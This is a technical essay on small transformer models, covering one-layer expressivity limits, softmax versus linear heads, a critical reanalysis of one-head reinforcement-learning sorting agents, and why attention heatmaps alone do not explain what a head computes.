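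Adding a feed-forward layer after the head doesn't remove the one-layer model's limitation, because Sanford and colleagues' bound holds whatever functions compute the embeddings, queries, keys, values and final output. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) cites a similar bound for recognising correctly nested brackets. For longer patterns, where the model must match the last $k$ tokens instead of one, an earlier construction used three layers with one head each, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers.

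But the bound is weak for short sequences. A single head of width 32 with 16-bit numbers has a size of 512. Since Alice rounds to $3p$ bits, $C$ is at least 3, and the inequality rules out such a model only above about 3,000 tokens. Most minimal models work on sequences of a few tokens, so the bound can't explain why one of them fails at induction.

### A ceiling that recurrent models pass

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, trained one-layer models on a closely related task. The input lists key-value pairs, such as A 6, I 9, C 7, followed by several of the keys, and the model must return the value paired with each, so C should give 7. The vocabulary has about 8,000 tokens, and any of them can be a key in one sequence and a value in the next, which prevents the model from memorising the pairs.

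In Okpekpe and Orvieto's comparison, one-layer attention reached 2% accuracy, no better than guessing. Increasing its width up to 2,048 made no difference, but with two layers even the narrowest model solved the hardest setting. Mamba, a recurrent model that reads the sequence in order and updates a running summary, reached 99% with one layer. The one-layer attention model also reached 99% when they added a convolution to mix each token with its neighbours before the head forms queries, keys and values. Applying the convolution to the keys alone was enough, because a key can then carry information about the preceding token, which the first layer supplies in the two-layer solution.

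Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that one-layer attention lacks the expressive power for the task, but the bound of Sanford and colleagues doesn't establish this at the widths tested. In one experiment, sequences of 256 tokens contained 16 pairs, and a model of width 2,048 failed. The 16 values amount to about 200 bits, far less than 2,048 numbers can hold. The head could in principle store all the pairs in its output vector, and the feed-forward layer, which these models have, could then do the lookup. So the widest models may have been unable to represent a solution, or they may just not have learned one.

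Researchers can easily mistake a training failure for a limit on what a model can compute. Arora and colleagues argued in 2023 that recurrent models need a hidden state about as large as the sequence is long. Okpekpe and Orvieto searched a finer grid of learning rates and found that Mamba, a recurrent model, could solve the task with a much smaller state. Its accuracy was near zero at most learning rates and near perfect in a narrow range, which a coarse search can miss. Two-layer attention worked across a wide range of learning rates.

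### Linear, ReLU and softmax heads

Researchers who want to prove theorems often replace the softmax with something simpler, and this can change how many heads a task needs. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, trained one-layer transformers to carry out one step of SARSA, a reinforcement-learning rule. SARSA estimates the value of an action as $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ is a vector that describes the state and action and $w$ is a vector of learned weights. After $n$ steps of experience it updates the weights:

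$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\,\phi_i, \qquad \delta_i = r_{i+1} + \gamma\, w\cdot\phi_{i+1} - w\cdot\phi_i$$

The error $\delta_i$ is a difference between outcome and prediction, like the one PPO computes using its critic. The transformer receives the recorded steps and the current $w$, and must output the new $w$. It learns by imitating the correct update, not from rewards of its own.

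A linear head, which uses its scores directly as weights without a softmax, can match the update rule exactly. The score between $w$ and step $i$ can equal the error $\delta_i$, since that is a sum of dot products, and the value vector can be $\alpha\phi_i$. The head then sums the products of scores and values over the steps. A head with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, drops every step with a negative error. Two such heads can recover those steps, because $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$. A softmax head cannot reproduce the update exactly, because its weights are all positive and sum to one.

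Liang and Lai let the trained models perform 100 updates on each of 100 new tasks, then measured the reward the resulting policies earned.

| Type of head | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.404 | not tested |
| ReLU | 0.219 | 0.402 |
| Softmax | 0.110 | 0.136 |
| SARSA itself | 0.403 | |

The linear and ReLU results match the algebra. Liang and Lai also explain the softmax plateau algebraically, arguing that a good approximation needs more heads. This is doubtful for two heads, which can approximate the update as closely as their numerical precision allows. When a score $x$ is small, $e^x$ is close to $1 + x$, so a softmax head whose scores are small multiples of $\delta_i$ gives each step a weight nearly proportional to $1 + x$, provided that a position with a zero value vector takes most of the attention and keeps the denominator nearly constant. A second head that scores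 all steps equally can subtract the 1. The result of 0.136 may therefore be a failure of training.

These results also show that a proof about linear attention may not apply to ordinary transformers, because one linear head was enough here but one softmax head, the kind most models use, was not.

### Where the logical work goes

When a model has a feed-forward layer, the head doesn't have to do all the computation. Shin and Matzinger (2025), in *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention*, show by construction that either component can perform the logic, although people often picture the head as gathering information and the feed-forward layer as doing the logic. In their task, each token belongs to a grammatical category, represented by a number, and the model has to identify the pair formed by each token's category and the previous token's category.

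In one of their solutions, attention only fetches the previous token's category, with a weight of 2, and the residual connection adds the current token's category with a weight of 1. The unequal weights preserve the order, so 3 followed by 2 is represented differently from 2 followed by 3. The feed-forward layer has a neuron for each ordered pair. For the input 3 followed by 2, the neuron for that pair receives $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$. The neuron for the reverse order receives $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 4$, and a threshold of 4 keeps it inactive.

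Another solution uses the query-key product to identify pairs of categories. The product can work as a lookup table that returns, for example, 32 for categories 3 and 2. The head computes it for every pair of positions in the text, adjacent or not, and the feed-forward layer then only has to discard the pairs that are not adjacent.

Shin and Matzinger also trained one-layer models to see which solution gradient descent tends to reach. They first had to deal with points where training gets stuck because the gradient vanishes even though the answer is wrong. They calculated where these points lie and found that all of them are degenerate cases, which a softmax or a rescaling can eliminate.

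A full layer can do the logic in either the head or the feed-forward part, so removing the feed-forward part forces the head to do it. If the feed-forward part is kept, training determines how the work is divided, and the researcher has to test both parts.

The table sets out what a minimal model gains and loses with each part.

| Part | Keep it if | Remove it if |
|---|---|---|
| Second head in a layer | The answer depends on an either-or combination of tokens, or one head fails across many seeds and learning rates | A hand-built one-head solution exists and training finds it |
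| Second layer | The model must find a token by what came before it, as in induction or recall | The answer depends only on each token and its position |
| Position embeddings | The answer depends on order, or accuracy falls without them, as it did on the name task | The answer does not depend on order and accuracy holds up without them, or inputs may be longer than the position table |
| Softmax | The conclusion concerns ordinary transformers | The aim is a proof about linear attention, or the task needs negative weights |
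| Feed-forward layer | The question is which part does the logic when both could | The question is what attention can do alone |
| Layer normalisation | Training is unstable without it | The output must split exactly into a head term and a direct path |
| Extra width | Accuracy still rises with width | Accuracy has stopped rising, as in one-layer recall, and another part is missing |

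## A worked example: one-head agents that learn to sort

Bhalla and colleagues trained their sorting agents to find out whether a wider model better represents a task that a narrower one already performs perfectly. They call what the agents learn a "world model", meaning a representation of the essential features of their environment, which here is a short list of numbers.

### The task

The agent receives the numbers 1 to 6, or 1 to 8, in random order, and swaps two neighbours at a time until the list is in ascending order. Six numbers allow five different swaps and eight allow seven. The agent can learn that 3 comes before 4 only from the reward, which it earns for a single ordering of the list.

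An inversion is any pair of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The list 2413 has three inversions, because 2 and 4 both come before 1, and 4 comes before 3. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of that pair only, so it removes one inversion if the pair was out of order and adds one if it wasn't. A list with $k$ inversions therefore takes at least $k$ neighbour swaps to sort. An agent that makes only correct swaps, meaning swaps of out-of-order neighbours, needs exactly $k$, whichever pair it starts with. A random list has 7.5 inversions on average at length 6 and 14 at length 8.

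Models trained on other versions of the sorting task have learned a different computation. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained one-layer, attention-only models to write out a list in ascending order. At each step, the model attends mainly to the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote, and copies it. *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* describes a similar pattern, which was clearest in models with one head. A swapping agent can't succeed by copying a number, because it has to output a position in the list.

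Each agent has learned token and position embeddings, a single-head attention block with a causal mask, and a linear output layer. Bhalla and colleagues trained agents with widths from 2 to 128, for 1 or 10 million swaps on lists of length 6 and 2 or 10 million on lists of length 8. All runs used the same PPO settings, including a learning rate of 0.00025, a discount of 0.99 and clipping at 0.1. Eight copies of the environment ran in parallel for 128 swaps each, so every round of training used 1,024 swaps. An attempt ended when the list was sorted or after 1,000 swaps.

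### What the reward favours

Bhalla and colleagues write that the environment "only incentivizes agents to eventually sort a sequence", and that an inefficient strategy may still earn a perfect reward. But PPO maximises discounted reward. With a reward of 1 for the swap that completes the list and −0.001 for every other swap, an agent that needs $k$ swaps receives

$$G(k) = \gamma^{\,k-1} - 0.001\,\frac{1-\gamma^{\,k-1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

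With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is about 0.957 for five swaps and 0.905 for ten, so the agents had a reason to prefer shorter paths. Most of the difference comes from the discount, since without it the returns would be 0.996 and 0.991. A wrong swap creates an inversion that the agent must later remove, so each mistake adds two swaps. One mistake on a list that needs five swaps lowers the return from 0.957 to about 0.936.

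The reward doesn't favour one correct swap over another, though. If an agent makes no mistakes, it finishes in the same number of swaps and earns the same return whichever out-of-order pair it fixes first. If trained agents prefer certain correct swaps, the preference must come from the architecture or the course of training.

The reward is also much harder to find at length 8. An agent that swaps at random visits every ordering equally often in the long run, so it reaches the sorted list about once in 720 swaps at length 6 and once in 40,320 at length 8. At length 8, fewer than 3% of its attempts would succeed within the 1,000-swap limit, and most early rounds of training would contain no successes. Bhalla and colleagues also attribute the failures at length 8 to the larger search space.

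### How often the agents are right

To measure accuracy, Bhalla and colleagues gave each agent every possible ordering and counted how often it chose a correct swap. Random choice would score 50%, because on average half of neighbouring pairs are out of order.

At length 6, the agents averaged 96.7% accuracy after 1 million swaps of training and 95.5% after 10 million. These averages include very narrow agents. Of the agents wider than 16, 99.2% reached perfect accuracy. At length 8, the average was 74.3% after 2 million swaps and 90.7% after 10 million, but most agents either became almost perfect or got stuck at a much lower level. Even among agents wider than 16, most never reached 100%.

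An agent with slightly less than 100% accuracy can still fail seriously, because a single wrong choice can trap it in a loop. Suppose an agent that sorts three numbers makes its only mistake on 132, where it swaps the first pair and gets 312. The only correct swap in 312 is the first pair again, which leads back to 132. If the agent always takes its most probable action, it will alternate between these two lists forever.

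Bhalla and colleagues describe another failure, the "local greedy trap", as common among narrow agents. They say the agent swaps the most obviously wrong neighbouring pair because it does not recognise that repairing a larger disorder can temporarily increase the number of "local inversions" (presumably out-of-order neighbours).

The number of out-of-order neighbouring pairs can rise even as a list gets closer to sorted. In 2413, only 4 and 1 are neighbours in the wrong order. Swapping them gives 2143, which has two such pairs, but the number of inversions falls from three to two. An agent that always swaps out-of-order neighbours cannot get trapped, because every swap removes an inversion and every unsorted list has at least one such pair. An agent would get stuck at 2413 if it never made a swap that increased the number of out-of-order neighbours, since all three possible swaps increase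 it to two. That is a different rule from swapping the most obviously wrong pair. The weak agents may well have relied on a poor local rule, but this explanation of their failure doesn't work, and Bhalla and colleagues don't report how often the trap occurred.

### The order in the last attention row

The agent makes its choice at the last position, and the last row of the attention matrix contains one value for each number in the list. Bhalla and colleagues found that these values tend to increase with the numbers, so 6 gets the highest value and 1 the lowest. They measured this as the share of pairs of numbers that the row puts in the right order, which would be 50% for a random row.

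At length 6, the average rose with width and levelled off at 87%, which leaves about two of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. At length 8, it levelled off at 78% among agents with near-perfect accuracy, which leaves about six of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. The less accurate agents reached 57%. At length 8, the more accurate agents therefore had more ordered rows on average, but this order could be either a cause or a by-product of their accuracy.

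The errors in the row are hard to reconcile with perfect accuracy. In the list 124356, the only correct swap exchanges 4 and 3. An agent that relied on the row alone would need a higher value for 4 than for 3, and the same holds for every other pair of consecutive numbers. The values can change from list to list, so the errors may occur only where they don't affect the choice of swap. Otherwise, accurate agents must also get information about order from elsewhere, such as the value vectors.

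Some narrow agents may not use an ordered row. Among agents with near-perfect accuracy, the order score is close to 50% at low widths and rises with width. Either these narrow agents sort by another method or the measure misses their ordering. For example, a head could give the smallest number the highest value, and the output layer could reverse the sign. This reversed code would work just as well, but the measure as defined would score it at 0%, so an even mixture of normal and reversed codes would average 50%. The average for wide agents is 87%, so reversed codes must have been rare among them, unless the researchers corrected for direction.

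For three numbers, one can easily construct an agent that needs no ordered row. Its head always attends to the middle position. If the middle number is 1, the agent swaps the first pair, and if it is 3, the agent swaps the second. If it is 2, an unsorted list must be 321, where both swaps are correct. This agent never makes a mistake, though its attention weights are the same for every list. The method doesn't extend to six numbers, because the middle of a longer list gives too little information about the rest.

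Bhalla and colleagues also argue that if the last row is ordered, the embedding table must have arranged the numbers along a consistent direction. Such a direction must exist, because for a given query the score is a linear function of the embedding. But we learn little from this about wide agents. In five or more dimensions, some direction will put six randomly placed points in any given order, so an untrained embedding table already contains the right one. Training may only have had to teach the head to use it.

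Calling such a code a "world model" is generous, because in reinforcement learning the term usually refers to a model that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The agent already receives the complete list as input, and the attention row replaces the list's arbitrary labels with values that reflect their order. The agent had to learn this order from rewards alone, but the row does not predict the effect of a swap. On the NeurIPS conference site, Bhalla and colleagues also call the agents "language-model-based", referring to their GPT-style design, though the agents' entire vocabulary is six or eight numbers.

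### The largest gap

If the values in the row follow the order of the numbers, the agent can find a correct swap by comparing neighbours. Suppose the weights in 2413 are proportional to the numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Subtracting each weight from the one to its left gives −0.2, 0.3 and −0.2. Only the middle difference is positive, and it marks the pair that is out of order. Bhalla and colleagues propose that the agents swap the pair with the largest such gap. If the row is perfectly ordered, this rule always gives a correct swap. They describe the agents' method as similar to bubble sort. However, this rule can start anywhere in the list, while bubble sort goes from one end to the other.

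To test the rule, they ranked the gaps in every list and recorded the rank of the agent's chosen swap. Among accurate agents, the choice matched the largest gap in 76.2% of lists at length 6 and 76.8% at length 8. It matched one of the two largest gaps in 94.0% of lists at length 6 and 92.5% at length 8.

Bhalla and colleagues do not compare these figures with a baseline, and an accurate agent would often match the rule by chance. Imagine an agent with a perfectly ordered row that picks at random among the correct swaps. If the list has $d$ out-of-order neighbouring pairs, their gaps are the $d$ largest, and the agent picks one of the top $m$ with probability $m/d$, or with certainty if $d \leq m$. Averaging over all unsorted lists of length $n$ gives

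$$\frac{1}{n!-1}\sum_{d=1}^{n-1} N(n,d)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{m}{d}\right),$$

where $N(n,d)$ is the number of lists with exactly $d$ such pairs. At length 6, there are 57, 302, 302, 57 and 1 lists with one to five pairs. The chance of picking the largest gap is therefore

$$\frac{57 + 302/2 + 302/3 + 57/4 + 1/5}{719} \approx 0.45.$$

At length 8, the counts for one to seven pairs are 247, 4,293, 15,619, 15,619, 4,293, 247 and 1.

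| Chosen swap matches | Length 6 | Length 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap, accurate agents | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Largest gap, random correct swap | 45% | 31% |
| One of two largest, accurate agents | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| One of two largest, random correct swap | 82% | 61% |

The agents clearly prefer large gaps. The evidence is stronger at length 8, although the raw percentages for the two lengths are almost the same. The 94.0% at length 6 is weaker evidence because half of the unsorted lists have at most two out-of-order pairs, so any correct swap in them is among the top two. The actual rows also contain errors, so their largest gap is sometimes between a pair that is already in order. A random correct choice would never match such a gap, so the true baseline is probably somewhat lower.

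The less accurate agents at length 8 chose one of the two largest gaps in 54.1% of lists. Picking at random from all seven swaps would give 29%, so even these agents showed some preference for large gaps.

Bhalla and colleagues also found that, across all agents, the order score accounts for 56% of the variance in how often an agent chose the largest gap. They suggest that future studies could use either measure in place of the other. But both measures come from the same attention row. When the row is ordered, the largest gap is always a correct swap, so even an agent that chose at random among correct swaps would choose it fairly often. Some of the correlation would therefore appear whether or not the agents used the largest-gap rule.

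It also matters whether they measured gaps in scores or in weights, which their paper leaves unclear. Take the list 512643 and suppose the score increases by 1 for each step from 1 to 6. The largest gap in scores is 4, between 5 and 1. After the softmax, the weights on these numbers are 0.233 and 0.004, a gap of about 0.23. The largest gap is now 0.55, between 6 and 4, which have weights of 0.634 and 0.086. The two versions of the rule predict different swaps, both correct. The order score is the same either way.

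### How the head could compute the gaps

According to Bhalla and colleagues, the value matrix and the final linear layer calculate the differences between neighbouring weights. They don't give the matrices for this, but it is possible to work out what they would have to do. At the last position, the head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and the linear layer turns it into a logit for each swap:

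$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,v_j, \qquad \text{logit}_i = u_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Here $w_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $u_i$ is the output vector for swapping positions $i$ and $i+1$, and $b_i$ is a constant. For the logit to be $w_i - w_{i+1}$, the value vector from position $i$ must contribute $+1$, the one from position $i+1$ must contribute $-1$, and the others nothing. The value vectors therefore need to encode a number's position, while the weights encode its size.

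The value vectors also contain information about the number itself. Every list contains the same numbers, so if the weight on a number depends only on that number, this extra part adds up to the same total for all 720 lists, and the constants $b_i$ can cancel it.

This calculation sets a minimum width. A list of length $n$ has $n-1$ gaps between neighbouring entries, and across all the lists no gap is a linear function of the others, so a linear layer can't recover them all exactly from a vector with fewer than $n-1$ coordinates. Reading out every gap therefore takes a width of at least 5 at length 6 and 7 at length 8.

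Picking only the winner takes less width. Subtracting the first swap's logit from every logit keeps the ranking the same and makes the first logit always zero. This leaves $n-2$ quantities, so a width of 4 can be enough for the readout at length 6, and a width of 6 at length 8. Even this may be more than necessary, because an agent earns the full return with any correct swap, even one without the largest gap. The agent that sorts three numbers by looking at the middle one needs only a single coordinate.

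The derivation also suggests why the rule fails to predict almost a quarter of the moves that accurate agents make. Suppose the output layer multiplies each gap by its own positive constant, so that the logit for swap $i$ is $c_i(w_i - w_{i+1})$. With an ordered row, out-of-order pairs still have positive logits and all other pairs have negative ones, so the agent is always right. But a pair with a large $c_i$ can have the highest logit even though its gap is not the largest. The reward does not push these constants to be equal. One could check this explanation by calculating each position's contribution to each logit from the trained matrices.

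### What the extra width does

After 10 million swaps of training, a width of about 6 was enough for close to 100% accuracy at length 6, but the order score and the match with the largest gap kept improving up to a width of about 30. Above that, little changed. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that extra width improves the representation even when it no longer improves performance. They suggest that making a model wider than necessary may be an easy way to make it more interpretable.

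Reading out the gaps requires a width of only 5 or 7, so this minimum can't explain why performance keeps improving up to a width of 30. The minimum also depends on the length of the list, whereas performance levelled off at about the same width for both lengths. Wider models may find this solution more easily. Because the keys and queries had the same dimension as the embeddings, a wider agent had both more room to represent the numbers and a larger attention head, trained at the same learning rate. Separating these two effects would require varying the width of the embeddings while keeping the head the same size.

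Width may instead change which solution the agents learn. The narrow agents that sort almost perfectly despite order scores around 50% suggest this. If they sort by another method, the average score rises with width because more agents have an ordered row, not because the same representation gradually improves in every agent. The averages that Bhalla and colleagues report fit both explanations. The distribution of scores at each width could help separate them, since two methods would tend to produce two clusters.

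*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* reports a case where width did have this effect. Its two-layer models have one head per layer and learn from correct answers to output 16 numbers in order. Some rely on both heads, while others still sort perfectly when the researchers remove the second. Across 70 models trained at each width, the share relying on both heads fell from 100% at width 32 to zero at width 80. Only the models that relied on both could sort lists much longer than those in training, so wider models were less likely to generalize to longer lists.

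Bhalla and colleagues speculate that the more structured representations of wide agents might transfer better to longer lists. They could not test this on their own agents because those have a fixed table of positions and a fixed set of swaps. The result for list-writing models shows that extra width can make transfer worse, but it doesn't refute the speculation, because the two studies differ in task, training and architecture.

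This matters more if some of the sorting agents had two layers. The model description mentions a single attention block, but the limitations refer to "1–2 layer" transformers, and the results are not broken down by number of layers. A two-layer agent has two attention matrices and so two last rows. If the averages include such agents, some of the change with width could come from a change in how they split the computation between layers.

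### Which claims the design supports

The study shows that a single attention head, with no feed-forward layer, is enough for an agent to learn to choose a correct swap for every ordering of six or eight numbers. The test covered all of these orderings, which rules out failures on rare inputs.

Bhalla and colleagues trained no agents with fixed attention, so they did not test whether learned attention is necessary. For a one-layer model without layer normalisation, the architecture partly answers this question. If the head gave every position the same weight, it would average the same six number embeddings and the same six position embeddings for every list, so its output would never change. The agent could then distinguish lists only by their last number, through the direct path. The lists 213456 and 132456 both end in 6, but each has only one correct swap, and the two swaps differ. Equal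 attention therefore can't sort six numbers in this model, largely because no other part of the model can compare numbers at different positions. The proof doesn't cover fixed but unequal weights, which are enough for three numbers.

The evidence for a mechanism is correlational. The attention row usually reflects the order of the numbers, and the agents choose large gaps far more often than chance. That makes the proposed circuit plausible, particularly at length 6, where almost every agent was accurate, so the averages leave out very few. At length 8, the evidence comes only from agents that succeeded, so it describes how successful agents tend to sort, not what this kind of training usually produces. Bhalla and colleagues report no ablations, such as overwriting the attention row to see whether the agent's choice changes as the rule predicts.

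They also partly credit reinforcement learning. They chose it in part because they think it tends to produce representations that match the causal structure of the environment, and they write that PPO "naturally encourages" structured representations. Every agent learned through PPO, so their results can't show whether this is true. The comparison between the two lengths is also limited, because the lengths share only the 10-million-swap runs. They propose a follow-up in which agents first learn optimal swaps from examples and then continue with reinforcement learning.

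Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that their study is narrow, covering only small single-head models on one task, in which only neighbouring numbers can be swapped. Limited computing power kept them from trying more list lengths or longer training, and they say the differences between the two lengths need further investigation. They present their findings as evidence of a general trend, not a complete account. They would like to see whether agents that can swap any two numbers discover a faster algorithm such as merge sort, and whether the ordered row still appears when the agent sees noisy numbers or only part of the list.

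## Why a readable attention pattern is not yet an explanation

Researchers usually draw a head's attention weights on one input as a heatmap, with one row for each attending position and darker cells for larger weights. Some of these maps look meaningful immediately. In the sorting agents' maps, for example, the last row roughly follows the order of the numbers. But the weights are only one of the quantities that determine the output, so a head can have a tidy pattern that contributes little or nothing to the answer.

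### What an attention map leaves out

The head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, which the attention map doesn't show. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, A and B, and the model has to answer yes or no. The third column shows how much full attention to a token would raise the logit of "yes" relative to "no".

| Token | Attention weight | Effect at full attention | Contribution |
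|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The map would show a head that attends mainly to A, yet B contributes twice as much to the answer.

Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector doesn't solve the problem, because the vector's direction matters too. Say the value vectors are (10, 0.5) for A and (0, 4) for B, and only the second coordinate affects the choice between yes and no. Weight times vector length is about 8 for A and 0.8 for B, but their contributions to the answer are still 0.4 and 0.8. The two-head solution to the four-string task is deliberately built so that the token that takes nearly all the attention has a value vector that adds nothing.

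Even the word "contribution" needs care. The weights sum to one, so the output for two tokens can also take the form

$$a_A v_A + a_B v_B = v_B + a_A\,(v_A - v_B).$$

The attention weights affect the output only through the difference between the two value vectors, so the attention pattern has no effect if the vectors are the same. If we add 1 to both effects in the table and subtract 1 from a constant elsewhere in the model, every output stays the same, but A now contributes more than B (1.2 versus 1.0). A safer test is to move some attention from one token to the other and see how the output changes. Moving 0.1 of the weight from A to B raises "yes" by 0.35 with or without this change to the effects and the constant.

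The attention map also leaves out the direct path around the head. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained a one-layer transformer to reproduce a string of brackets. It was right more than 90% of the time, and its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. Copying a bracket takes no information from any other position, so the model can send each bracket along the direct path. Someone who saw only the map might wrongly conclude that closing brackets play a special role in the task. In a four-layer model trained on the same task, some heads again attended to closing brackets, a readable pattern unrelated to the task, while others attended to the current position, which fits copying.

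In a model with several layers, a column of the attention map is labelled with one token, but that position may also carry information from other tokens. If the first layer has moved information from position 2 to position 5, a second-layer head that attends to position 5 may be using information about the token at position 2. Other parts of the model can also cancel what a head adds, as the contrastive head does in Adhikari's name task.

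### Brackets that cancel

Wen and colleagues asked how closely attention has to reflect the structure of a task. They used a Dyck language, an artificial language with simple rules whose strings are correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The depth at any point in a string is the number of brackets still open.

The textbook method for such strings of brackets uses a stack. A program puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and removes it when its partner arrives. The next closing bracket must match the one on top, which is the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that focused on this bracket, and others had built a transformer by hand that worked this way, so there was reason to think that transformers learn to imitate a stack.

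The models in the main experiments had two layers with one head each, feed-forward layers and a width of 50. They learned to predict the next bracket in strings with two types of bracket, a depth of at most 4 and a length below 28. In the test, all of them named the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most did not have the stack-like attention pattern.

To find out which attention patterns are possible, Wen and colleagues analysed models with a "minimal first layer", which passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. The second head has to find the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. A closed pair of brackets does not affect what may come next, and they derive a condition on the head from this fact in their proof.

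Take a string that ends in a closing bracket and insert $\beta$ copies of some matched pair. At the last position, the head adds up value vectors, each multiplied by the exponential of its score. Call the sum over the original string $R$ and the sum over one inserted pair $S$. In these models, layer normalisation follows directly after the head and rescales its output to length 1, so the softmax's denominator drops out and the next part of the model receives

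$$\frac{R + \beta S}{\lVert R + \beta S \rVert}.$$

If $S$ is not zero, this vector approaches $S/\lVert S \rVert$ as $\beta$ grows, and the contribution of $R$ vanishes. But only $R$ carries the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. The direct path can't supply that type, because it carries only the type and depth of the final bracket. Two strings that need different closing brackets would therefore lead to the same prediction. A model that is right at every length must have $S = 0$, meaning that the two brackets of a pair cancel.

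For the two terms in $S$ to cancel, the value vectors (after the normalisation has subtracted the mean of their coordinates) must point in opposite directions, and the scores must satisfy

$$s_{\text{open}} - s_{\text{close}} = \ln \frac{\lVert v_{\text{close}} \rVert}{\lVert v_{\text{open}} \rVert}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which bracket is attending, so the gap between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner has to be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. This is the balance condition. Wen and colleagues prove that it is necessary as long as no value vector becomes zero when its mean is subtracted. It is also sufficient in a model they construct, which has a six-layer feed-forward network after the second head.

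The condition allows very different attention maps. If the value vectors in a pair are equally long, the two brackets must receive equal weight. If the closing bracket's vector is three times as long, the opening bracket must receive three times the weight, and if the opening bracket's vector is longer, the closing bracket must receive more. Someone looking at the heatmaps might describe the first head as treating both brackets alike, the second as a detector of opening brackets and the third as a detector of closing brackets, even though matched pairs cancel exactly in all three.

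Even a head that gives every position the same weight can solve the task. The first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, which gives the depth divided by the number of positions. A start marker contributes 1 divided by the same number, so the ratio of the two gives the depth. Without the marker, "(" and "((" would have the same average. In the second layer, the matched pairs cancel, which leaves the unmatched opening brackets with their types and depths. The feed-forward network then picks the deepest one.

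Wen and colleagues confirmed this by training models with query and key weights fixed at zero. These models were right more than 99% of the time, so learned attention is not necessary for this task. A one-layer, attention-only sorting agent can't succeed with equal attention weights, but the bracket models have a second layer and two feed-forward networks to perform the remaining computation.

The proof assumes perfect predictions at every length, which real training only approaches on short strings. For models that come close to the best possible loss on strings of length $N$, Wen and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the leftover effect of a pair is at most proportional to $1/N$. The result also changes if layer normalisation comes after the residual connection, as it does in an arrangement closer to GPT's. A similar condition is then still necessary, but it no longer guarantees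 success at every length, because the head's output can shrink towards zero as the string grows.

They also tested models trained on strings shorter than 28 brackets on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and the models with larger violations of balance tended to do worse. They then penalized models during training for changing their predictions when a block of nested brackets came before the string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. When they trained on unfinished strings instead of complete ones, the penalty still helped, but the violations no longer predicted which models would do well. A heatmap isn't enough to judge balance, because balance depends on both the scores and the value vectors.

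### How much the pattern changes with the seed

The theory shows that many attention patterns can work, but training might still favour one. Wen and colleagues therefore trained each kind of model from 40 seeds and compared the second-layer attention weights on a single string of 16 brackets. They measured how far two sets of weights differed by summing the squared differences between corresponding entries.

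| Models compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Position embeddings | 2.20 |
| No position embeddings | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |

They conclude that different seeds lead to very different heads, since 2.20 and 2.27 are close to the figure for random patterns, but the comparison supports this less than it seems to. Two rows that put all their weight on different positions differ by 2, so a total of 2.20 could come from one complete disagreement or from many small ones. Random rows spread their weight over many positions, which keeps them fairly close to each other, so their figure is well below the maximum of around 30 for a string of this length. A variation close to the random figure therefore doesn't mean that the heads attend at random.

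Other experiments in the same paper give stronger evidence. In two-layer models with a slightly different architecture, the second-layer variation was between 7.0 and 9.3, compared with 3.33 for random patterns. In models trained on unfinished strings, the variation reached 11.9 with position embeddings and 14.5 without. Wen and colleagues attribute the highest value to a split between heads that attend mostly to the current position and heads that attend mostly to the start of the string.

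This counts against the argument that a single head leaves little room for different solutions, because every two-layer model in the table had one head per layer and their attention still varied between seeds. The minimal first layer cut that variation to about a ninth. Wen and colleagues suggest that its structural constraints limited the solutions that training could reach. This partly supports the case for minimal models, because it shows that constraining a model can make its attention more reproducible. But they fixed the first layer's output in advance, which gave the second head the depth of every bracket without the model having to learn it. Removing heads or layers alone does not constrain a model in this way.

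The agreement also held for only one encoding of type and depth. When Wen and colleagues changed the encoding or the learning rate, the minimal models learned other patterns, most of which were not stack-like either. A pattern that appears with every seed may therefore reflect the researcher's settings as much as the task.

First-layer attention, by contrast, hardly varied in the two-layer models, with values between 0.05 and 0.18. This is only weak evidence that attention would be stable in one-layer models, because their single head has to perform the entire task, while in a two-layer model the second head can perform most of it.

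The same paper extends the criticism from attention patterns to single weight matrices. Wen and colleagues prove that one can usually prune a sufficiently large random transformer to approximate either of two smaller transformers, while keeping any one chosen matrix the same in both versions. One therefore cannot tell from that matrix alone which of the two functions the network computes. Wen and colleagues call methods that examine one component at a time "myopic", but accept that researchers can still work out a particular model's complete circuit. Gross and colleagues showed that this is feasible for a one-layer, attention-only model by examining both of the head's circuits and the direct path.

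### Recovering a head from its answers

A more recent result seems to favour one-head models. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, prove that someone who can choose a single head's inputs and see its outputs can work out its parameters exactly. Their model takes a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and returns one number:

$$f(X) = \sum_i a_i\,(x_i \cdot v), \qquad a = \text{softmax}\!\left(x_1^\top W x_N,\ \dots,\ x_N^\top W x_N\right).$$

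The matrix $W$ combines the query and key matrices, and the vector $v$ combines the value and output matrices.

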